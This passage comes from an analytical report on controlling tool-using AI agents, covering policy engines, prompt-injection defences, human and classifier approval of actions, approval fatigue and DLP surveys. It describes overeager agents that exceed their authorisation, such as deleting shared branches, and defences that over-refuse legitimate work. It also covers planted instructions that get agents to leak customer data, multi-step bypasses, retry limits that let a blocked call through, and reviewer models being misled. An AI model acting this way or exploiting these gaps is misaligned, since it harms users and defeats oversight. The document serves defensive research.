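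*Think Before You Act* (2026), also from corresponding author Segev Shlomov, presents JevAct, a system that checks tool calls before they run. A language model first turns the company's written policy into program code and a list of yes-or-no questions. Before the agent changes a booking, for example, the code checks dates and amounts in the tool results, and a smaller model answers questions such as whether the customer confirmed the change. If the call fails a check, the agent receives an explanation and can try again.

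In the main comparison, each agent model attempted each task three times, both with and without JevAct. On 114 telephone-support tasks, all eight models improved with JevAct, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On 50 airline tasks, four of six models improved on this measure and two got worse. On 800 function-calling tasks, all nine models improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

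A further test with GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks separated the parts of the system:

| Check before each change to a booking | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every call sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Questions to the smaller model only | 57.1% |
| Program code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

The second row is a useful control because an agent might improve just from having a second chance to think. Here, a second chance alone did nothing. Most of the improvement came from ordinary code. However, each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks. With another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every call back helped as much as the real check. The gain on telephone support also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

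JevAct would be a weak defence against a manipulated agent. It can send a call back at most twice, then runs the agent's next proposal unchecked. If the support agent kept proposing the same email, JevAct would release it on the third attempt. This limit makes sense for an agent that hasn't been manipulated and might otherwise get stuck, but to enforce a ban, JevAct would have to keep refusing the call however many times the agent proposed it.

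The researchers labelled 260 calls from development runs and found that 101 were wrong. Of those, 42 passed every question derived from the policy, because the questions covered the company's rules and not what the customer had asked for. For example, an agent may follow every rule about cancellations and still cancel the wrong booking. Even perfect enforcement of the questions would have let these 42 calls through, and this limit applies to any policy engine.

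### A rule in the prompt against an enforced rule

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* directly compares the two approaches. The test used a support agent for an invented bank that required verified authorisation for any access to a sensitive customer's records. The agent's check for deposit accounts was sound, but developers later added services for loans, brokerage and client records that never called it.

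Microsoft ran the same 72 prompts in three conditions. The unchanged agent broke the rule in 8% of cases, and an agent with a defensive prompt broke it in 6%. The rate was 0% with a policy enforced through the Agent Control Specification. Every service attached a risk label to its records, and the policy checked that label, so one policy covered all the services. The agent did not refuse legitimate requests in any condition.

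If these percentages refer to all 72 prompts, they correspond to about six, four and zero violations. A difference of four to zero is weak statistical evidence. If the prompt and the policy were equally reliable and exactly one of them failed in each of four cases, there would be a one in eight chance that the same one failed every time (2 × 0.5^4 = 0.125). The policy's mechanism is a better reason to expect it to keep working, because it denies access whenever the label is present, however persuasive the customer is.

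In the second test, customers pressured the agent by claiming an authority they could not prove. No field in the request distinguished them from honest customers, so a fixed rule could not tell them apart. Microsoft used 120 new cases to compare a stricter prompt with a classifier, a model that judges each request.

| Control | Forbidden requests granted | Legitimate requests mishandled |
|---|---|---|
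| Stricter prompt | 0% | 47% |
| Classifier outside the agent | 0% | 27% |

The prompt was as safe as the classifier but handled legitimate requests far worse. The original agent also mishandled 27% of legitimate requests, so the classifier did not add to these errors, though few banks would accept that rate. Rules in a prompt can therefore stop every attack in a test by making the agent refuse too many requests.

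Microsoft generated the cases with its own testing tool and wrote about them to promote that tool and the specification. The company says the results illustrate a method and are not an estimate of how often such failures occur in production.

### When zero violations follow from the definition

One claim about Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is that agents violated policy in 26.67% of cases when the rules were in a prompt and in 0.00% when the toolkit enforced them. Neither these figures nor a test that could have produced them appears in Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), or in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (2026), a later post by Siddique, one of the toolkit's developers.

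The claim is hard to judge without the number of cases. A rate of 26.67% could be 4 of 15, 8 of 30 or 16 of 60. With 15 cases, zero violations would still be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 18%.

The definition of a violation matters even more. If a violation is a forbidden call that runs anyway, a working policy engine always has a violation rate of zero, because it denies every forbidden call. A test that uses this definition can find bugs in the engine, but it cannot show that customers are safer. It would also bias a comparison towards enforcement, because rules in a prompt do not guarantee that forbidden calls are blocked.

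A more informative definition would count harmful outcomes, such as a customer's data reaching an outsider, and would leave the labelling to people who did not write the policy. An engine can fail by this definition if a rule is missing, a detector overlooks a secret or a call bypasses the enforcement point. The deposit check in Microsoft's bank agent worked correctly wherever it ran, so it would have scored 0% on the first definition, but the agent as a whole broke the bank's requirement in 8% of cases.

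Two details in Siddique's post show why the method would need careful description. The toolkit's demonstrations can run without a live model. Such scripted demonstrations show what the software does, but they don't measure how often a real agent breaks a rule. The toolkit also has a "soft-block" setting for agents that depart from their declared plan, which lets the action go ahead but lowers the agent's trust score and sends an alert. Whether a test finds zero violations could depend on whether it counts such actions.

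The toolkit's launch post gives a delay of less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of policy checks. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS, which also includes scanning the content and sending it to a separate server and back.

### Deciding by content or by origin

AEGIS bases its decisions mainly on what a call contains, while other designs use where the data came from and where it may go. In the support case, the outside address might come from an instruction planted in a ticket. A content scanner would have to detect something suspicious in the email, but an engine that tracks origins needs only a record that the address came from untrusted text and a rule against sending customer records to such an address.

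Three designs are well-known examples of control that does not rely on recognising an attack:

- CaMeL derives the sequence of actions from the user's request, keeps untrusted data from changing that sequence, and restricts where each piece of data may go.
- FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before a call runs.
- Progent limits which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. It resembles an ordinary permission system more than the other two do.

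Clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past these designs. If the policy forbids sending a customer record to an address from a ticket, the email is blocked however innocent it looks. But legitimate work also depends on untrusted text. A customer may write, "Please send the invoice to my accountant at this address," and an engine that rejects every address from a ticket would block this request too. A content scanner would allow it unless something in it matched a pattern. Content scanners are also easier to install. AEGIS, for example, works with 14 agent frameworks without changes to the agent's code.

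Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tried to keep the strict rules while giving the agent more freedom. In their system, a language model fills in a fixed set of fields about each proposed call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call based on those fields. Before the company uses the rules, a solver called Z3 searches every possible combination of field values for one that would break a security requirement:

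`∃ r, v: r is a valid record, the policy gives decision v for r, and v violates the requirement`

If the solver finds such a combination, the developers revise the policy. If it finds none, the policy satisfies the requirement for every possible record. The proof does not cover the language model that fills in the fields, so if that model labels the attacker's address as user-supplied, the rules will treat it as user-supplied.

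Zhang and colleagues tested four agent models on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in emails, web pages and other tool results. AgentDyn has 560 test cases, and many of its tasks require the agent to follow some instructions from third parties and ignore others. The comparison included CaMeL, Progent and two other defences, DRIFT and ACE. DRIFT checks each action against rules that it updates as the agent works, and ACE makes the agent write an abstract plan before it chooses tools. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the four models when no defence was used.

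| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACE | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

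On AgentDojo, Progent let the agent complete more tasks than ActGov did and stopped nearly as many attacks. ActGov did better on AgentDyn, where the other defences blocked most of the useful work. CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks with any of the four models, which is no better than denying every action.

These results are not conclusive evidence against CaMeL. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to their own test, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's system than their own. They did not test FIDES. The general pattern is still plausible, because AgentDyn consists of the kind of tasks that strict separation makes difficult.

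#### What the protection costs

Without any defence, fewer than 9% of attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro succeeded, so a defence had few successful attacks to prevent. On AgentDyn, ActGov prevented about 8 successful attacks per 100 attacked tasks. With ActGov, the agent also completed about 22 fewer tasks per 100 under attack, and 17 fewer per 100 without an attack.

Suppose an attacker targets 1% of a company's tasks. Let *H* be the harm from one successful attack and *C* the cost of one failed task. ActGov is worth using if the harm it prevents exceeds the work it loses:

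`0.01 × 0.079 × H > (0.99 × 0.167 + 0.01 × 0.218) × C`

This gives *H* > 212 *C*. A successful attack would have to do more harm than about 210 failed tasks, which is plausible for a leaked access key but not for a wrong calendar entry. With Qwen3.6-flash, ActGov caused no loss on tasks without an attack, and the same calculation gives a threshold of only 1.5 failed tasks. AgentDyn has just 60 user tasks, so part of the difference between the two models may be due to chance. A company should measure the loss on its own tasks before it uses such a figure.

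The policies also transferred poorly between benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues used the AgentDojo policy on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of tasks in runs without an attack. With the AgentDyn policy on AgentDojo, it completed 22.4%. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools would probably need to build a new policy.

The main results may overstate how well the policy would work on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark into halves for building and testing the policy, but they split it by pairs of user task and attack, so the same user task could appear in both halves with a different attack. People also reviewed the policies in the main test. When the researchers removed this review and let a model build the policy from half of the training data, attack success stayed below 1%, but the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell to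 between 28.3% and 53.3%, depending on which model wrote the rules.

### Calls that are harmful only in combination

A check on single calls can miss an attack that consists of several permitted steps. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives an example with two harmless tools, one that reads records from a database and one that updates a project page on GitHub. A company might permit both, but an agent that reads customer records and then writes them into a public project has leaked them. ToolGuardian's policy denies the write because the agent has already read the customer records.

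Ravindran and Deochake wrote the policy in three forms: logic rules that a solver evaluates, ordinary program code, and instructions for a language model. They tested each on the same 20 scenarios, 12 with one call and 8 with several. All three produced the right decision every time. Ravindran and Deochake note that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the score shows that the software does what they intended but is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar workflows. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, a perfect score on 20 of them would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%, by the rule of three.

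With the rules about combinations removed, the program code still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight longer ones. With the detailed rules removed from its instructions, the language model made five errors in 20 scenarios, four of which were needless refusals. The facts about each tool stayed the same, so the errors came from the missing policy and not from poor detection.

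Ravindran and Deochake separately tested the decision to admit a tool, using eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. Given evidence from descriptions, system calls and trial runs, the logic rules rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones, an F1 score of 0.86 for rejections. After the researchers added source code analysis, the rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. Overall accuracy fell from 88% to 81% because powerful but legitimate tools look dangerous when the analysis covers everything they can do.

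The score of 0.86 also doesn't reflect how restrictions hinder useful work, because the scoring counted a restricted tool as a correct admission. When the logic rules had this evidence, they restricted every harmless tool they admitted. How much those restrictions would slow an agent down is unknown. ToolGuardian also has no attack success rate, because the test scored decisions on prepared cases and did not test a live agent against an attacker.

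### An experiment on the order of the checks

None of these studies tests whether the order of detection, policy and masking matters. AEGIS always scans before it applies the policy. The tests of JevAct and ToolGuardian remove parts of the system but do not reorder them. *BodhiPromptShield* comes closer, because it varied when masked values were restored, but it did not move the policy decision. The arguments for one order over another therefore still rest mostly on reasoning and worked examples.

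An experiment could settle how much the order matters by keeping the detector, the policy, the masking software and the agent's model the same and changing only the sequence. Three steps have six possible orders:

| Order | What the order changes |
|---|---|
| Detect, decide, mask | The policy has all the findings and the original text |
| Detect, mask, decide | The policy has the findings but reads masked text |
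| Mask, detect, decide | The detector may miss what masking removed |
| Mask, decide, detect | The findings come too late for the decision |
| Decide, detect, mask | The findings come too late, but the detector reads the original text |
| Decide, mask, detect | The findings come too late and the detector reads masked text |

The researchers would first record a large set of proposed calls and replay the same set through all six orders, so that any difference in the results would come from the order. The set should include emails that send an access key to an attacker, emails with harmless ticket numbers that resemble identity numbers, and calls whose recipient needs the real value. People who do not know which order produced which result should decide the right outcome for each call in advance.

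The experiment should record at least these outcomes:

- whether a secret reached an unauthorised recipient
- whether a secret reached an outside provider that runs the detector
- whether the security team received an alarm about a real attack
- whether the engine blocked or damaged a legitimate call
- whether an approver saw the same content that the tool received

A single "violation rate" would hide the most interesting differences. In the earlier example, masking first might protect the access key but lose the alarm, and a combined score could count that as a success.

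Replay cannot show what the agent does after a refusal, so a second stage would need live agents. A blocked agent may give up, ask the user or try another route, and some orders may lead to more blocked calls than others. In this stage, researchers should run each task several times and measure how often attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its task with and without attacks.

The sample would need to be larger than in most of the studies above, because only the calls on which two orders disagree help to compare them. Suppose two orders disagree on 5% of calls, and the better one is right in three quarters of those cases. The researchers would need about 30 disagreements, or about 600 calls, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing all six orders would take more calls, because testing many pairs raises the risk of a chance result.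 Showing that an order misses fewer than about 1% of attacks would take 300 attacks with no misses, as with the labelled traffic in the previous section. Repeated runs of one task should not count as separate attacks.

The researchers should also repeat the replay with masking software that reports its removals to the policy engine, and measure how many alarms this partial remedy saves. If few alarms are then lost when masking runs first, the order of the components matters less than whether they share this information.

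## Studies of human approval

Holding a call for approval is useful only if the reviewer rejects harmful calls and approves legitimate ones. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens of permission prompts a day.

### How often people accept a prompt

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may not be a trend.

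A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer accepts 99%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands, but suspects that many users click through without reading. It bases this partly on the fact that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

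Users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after answering too many. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and so permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. OpenAI found similar habits among internal users of its coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026).

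Reviewers may also become less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency doesn't explain the change. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents had improved.

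People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it, not just by answering prompts. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Usage data like these don't measure whether people made the right decisions.

### Reviewer models in place of people

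Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a language model classifier screens many of the calls that a user would otherwise have to approve. The company made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The engineering post describes a design in which fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. The classifier then quickly allows or blocks each remaining call, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks a call, a second stage reasons through the call before making the final decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

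Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked (false positives) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous calls allowed (false negatives) | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed (false negatives) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

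An overeager agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. For example, a user asks it to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but allows more overeager actions.

Anthropic built the classifier, assembled the test sets and measured the results itself. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

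OpenAI's Auto-review gives a similar job to a second Codex agent. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so it stopped for a person three times instead of 720.

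OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real traffic. This isn't comparable to Anthropic's 93% or 97%, because a model gave the approvals. The sample contained only requests that users had already approved, so the figure measures agreement with users who may have been careless. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three main categories. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of those misses not serious enough to block. These are OpenAI's own measurements too. Its testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

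Outside tests of auto mode have produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one that used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to cancel a job. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Some of the dangerous actions never reached the classifier, but it missed 70% of those that did. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking.

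*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Auto mode approved 285 of 291 calls that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, such as deleting a folder in a different project. The researchers defined these violations to suit their own rival system and acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. Still, miss rates of 17% on one test and 81% on another suggest that a company's own rate will depend heavily on how vague its users' instructions are.

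### A dangerous command among routine ones

An experiment can measure mistakes directly because the researchers know which calls are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

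Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is the most direct evidence of fatigue in these studies. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for developers in general. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and someone responsible for a live customer database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also published the study to support a product decision. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that accounting for these problems would probably change its size but not its direction, at least for obviously dangerous commands.

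The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### What more detail in the prompt achieves

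The wording of an approval prompt may conceal the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent fill `report.csv` with raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks permission to email that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a person who sees only this last step has no reason to refuse.

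The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
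| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and described the combined effect of the steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether that effect broke the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, and the benefit of reorganising those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. The extra detail also roughly doubled decision time and made people refuse slightly more harmless requests.

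*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) reports a much smaller study, in which ten experienced researchers and developers gave 60 responses across three layouts. They never made an unsafe approval, which left almost no room for improvement. Careful experts with a few cases to study may not need a better layout, but this result is little evidence of how someone would perform after answering dozens of prompts in a day.

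### One harmful call in thirteen

Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, but harmful calls should be far rarer in ordinary work. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. The engine holds all 10, along with 1.2% of the harmless calls, which is the false-alarm rate from the AEGIS test:

`false alarms = 0.012 × 9,990 ≈ 120`

`harmful share of held calls = 10 / (10 + 120) ≈ 7.7%`

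So at most one held call in thirteen is harmful, and the share is lower if the detector misses some harmful calls. A reviewer who approves every call without reading it is right at least 92% of the time and gets no complaints about delays.

Security researchers studied habits like this before AI agents, and Hossain and colleagues cite two examples. In a 2010 experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in a 2013 study of browser security warnings that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

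Reviewing 130 held calls a day at 33 seconds each takes about 72 minutes, which is manageable. Approving all 10,000 calls would take about 45 hours, even with the shortest prompt, which takes 16 seconds.

The value of those 72 minutes depends on the reviewer. If she did as well as the participants who used Hossain and colleagues' best screen, about two of the ten harmful calls would run, and she would refuse about 17 of the 120 harmless ones. If she did as badly as Anthropic's testers, nearly nine of the harmful calls would run, so holding calls for her review would be little better than allowing them after a delay. Denying all 130 calls would stop every harmful one but also block the 120 legitimate ones. The figure of ten harmful calls is an assumption. A reviewer who expects one call in thirteen to be harmful will probably also miss more harmful calls than a reviewer who expects one in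 two.

Better detection would help by raising the share of held calls that are harmful. At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% and false-negative rate of 17%, the engine would hold about 40 harmless calls and 8 harmful ones, so one in six would be harmful. But a higher share doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 adults from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group judged all 18 actions, and another judged only ten that a model had selected, including all seven unrequested ones. The group with the filtered selection did no better, blocking 53.9% of the unrequested actions compared with 59.6% for the group that judged all 18.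 Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so filtering might help more over a full working day.

### What the approver should see

Someone reviewing the support agent's email may have no right to see the customer's identity number. Masking the number protects the customer's privacy, but it can also hide the reason to reject the email.

A good label can often hide sensitive data and still give the approver enough information to decide. If `ID NUMBER` replaces 987-65-4321, the approver can still tell that the value should not go to a stranger. `REMOVED` is too vague, because the hidden text might be a harmless order number. The label should also include the number of values it covers, since one customer's number and a list of 500 call for different decisions. The recipient's address should normally stay visible, because it may be the only sign of an attack.

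The agent might put another customer's identity number in the reply, and that number would have the same label as the correct one. Software with access to the customer records could compare the two and show the approver the message "This number belongs to a different customer." Hossain and colleagues' screen similarly shows that a file came from raw invoice rows, so the reviewer can object without reading the rows.

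The approver then has to trust that statement. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, so their screen links each claim to the events behind it. If those events contain masked data, checking the claim may expose what the masking was meant to protect. A reasonable compromise is to let a smaller group of authorised reviewers reveal a value when the label and the comparison leave real doubt. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan tested masked prompts, so their results don't show how many bad requests masking would cause people to approve.

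Reviewer models pose the same problem. Anthropic withholds tool results and the agent's own explanations from its classifier so that planted instructions and clever excuses can't influence its decisions. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up. In the support case, it wouldn't detect that the outside address came from a ticket, but it could still flag that no user had asked the agent to send an access key.

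The classifier performed worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included the withheld text. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

### When to ask, and whom

**Approval of each action** lets the reviewer judge the actual recipient and content, provided the software runs exactly what she approved. It was the most protective of the three designs in Yan's study, but it produces many prompts, and each gives a limited view. Some systems therefore ask less often. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of its 48 participants preferred it. The experiment measured efficiency, not how much harm people caught.

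**Approval of a plan** replaces many small decisions with one that people may take more seriously, judging by Anthropic's 39% rejection rate. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later call. For example, "Look up the customer and reply to her ticket" is a good plan, and it doesn't contain the attacker's address. The agent may not read the planted instruction until after the reviewer has approved the plan. Plan approval therefore needs an engine that checks each call against the plan.

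**Standing approval with limits** lets a person approve similar actions in advance. In a pre-study questionnaire for *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The researchers then offered versions limited to a particular folder or type of action. Participants chose these in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% for an unlimited "Always Allow" in an ordinary interface. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of calls, and the system asked again when the agent went outside the limits. This approach is vulnerable to mistakes in how the software recognises those limits, and this system uses a language model to classify each call.

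People may also put off decisions when asked to set rules in advance. A third group in Yan's study wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only 39.6% of unrequested actions, about 20 percentage points less than the people who judged every action. Yan's design doesn't show why they approved so many. Some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which all 31 people who were asked allowed. But 17 of 23 also let it read private messages that the task didn't require. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't judge its approval system by asking users whether they feel in control.

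**A second reviewer** can catch what the first one misses, but only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic's experiment makes it possible to check this for a person and a model. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person | 143 (13.6%) |
| Classifier | 937 (89.0%) |
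| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

Adding human review to the classifier gained 0.6 percentage points. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one person has approved a long run of requests, but did not test this. Two reviewers may also each assume that the other has read the request carefully.

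Human review may add more if the engine sends the reviewer only the cases it cannot decide. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where each file came from, reports "unknown" when it lacks evidence. In a test with 120 violations and 120 harmless requests, it reported "unknown" only eight times, but it missed seven violations. When it blocked both violations and unknowns without human review, unsafe actions by one agent fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to a reviewer with a note of what evidence is missing. The support agent's engine could likewise deny an email that contains an access key and hold for review a customer's request to send an invoice to her accountant.

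## Surveys and incident reports

In surveys, managers describe the controls their companies use every day. The surveys cover far more systems than the experiments do, but the managers may not know exactly how those systems behave. Incident reports describe single failures in more detail.

### How often DLP blocks a leak

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals for *DLP in the AI Era* (2026). Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16% said data loss prevention (DLP) blocked their most significant incident before any data left.

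IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the 16% as a share of all reported detections, and adds that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone. According to the Alliance's own wording, however, each respondent reports only their most significant incident, and an attempt that the software blocked will seldom seem the most significant.

Suppose a company has 20 attempted leaks a year, its software blocks each with probability 0.9, and its staff consider any real leak more significant than any blocked attempt. They will name a blocked attempt only if the software blocked all 20:

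`0.9^20 ≈ 0.12`

Only 12% of such companies could report a block, although their software stops 90% of leaks. If every company had one incident, the actual block rate would be 16%. The survey result fits either case. It also covers only respondents who had lost data, so it probably leaves out some companies whose software blocked everything.

The Alliance's sponsor, Jazz, sells a DLP product and advertises that rule-based DLP "is broken". The result suits that message, and asking about the most significant incident tends to make existing products look bad.

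Respondents chose generative AI more often than any other possible route for data leaks, but only 29% said they could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to such tools. Asking about a specific task leaves less room for optimism than asking people whether they have good visibility. If the 433 respondents were a random sample of the profession, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The figure is still self-reported, and respondents who say they can produce the report may never have checked it for gaps.

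The survey answers can't include leaks that nobody noticed, and a security team would have trouble counting leaks that happen without the employer's knowledge. IT Brew also mentions a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, in which 32% of people who use AI at work said they had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing.

Software counts don't depend on people's memory, but they can be hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* reports that the security company Zscaler counted over 410 million data loss prevention (DLP) policy violations related to ChatGPT, 99% more than a year earlier. Transfers of company data to AI tools rose by 93% over the same period. If ChatGPT traffic grew at that rate too, violations per transfer rose by only about 3%. The total also includes false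 alarms, because any match with a rule counts as a violation.

### How many agents act without a person

In a 2026 EY survey of senior AI executives at large US companies, 85% of those whose organisations use agentic AI said that some of their systems act without real-time human involvement. Help Net Security reported the figure in *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP*, which announces a product for controlling such agents, so the vendor has an interest in a high number.

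Because of the word "some", the 85% includes both a company with one unsupervised agent that looks up opening hours and a company whose agents transfer money unsupervised.

The 85% figure appears to come from the survey that EY (2026) announced in September. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports a sample of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies valued above $1 billion, 91% of which were piloting or deploying agentic AI. If the 85% refers only to respondents from that 91%, it represents about 156 of 184 people.

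Other surveys on similar questions produced answers that seem to conflict. Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations* describes a survey of 545 senior executives by the consultancy Genpact and HFS Research. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* covers a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research company Vanson Bourne. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a later survey of 1,754 business and government leaders in 25 countries, which the firm conducted with Oxford Economics.

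| Survey | What organisations reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, US executives | Some agentic systems act without real-time human involvement | 85% |
| Genpact and HFS Research | People keep final approval over most actions | Nearly 80% |
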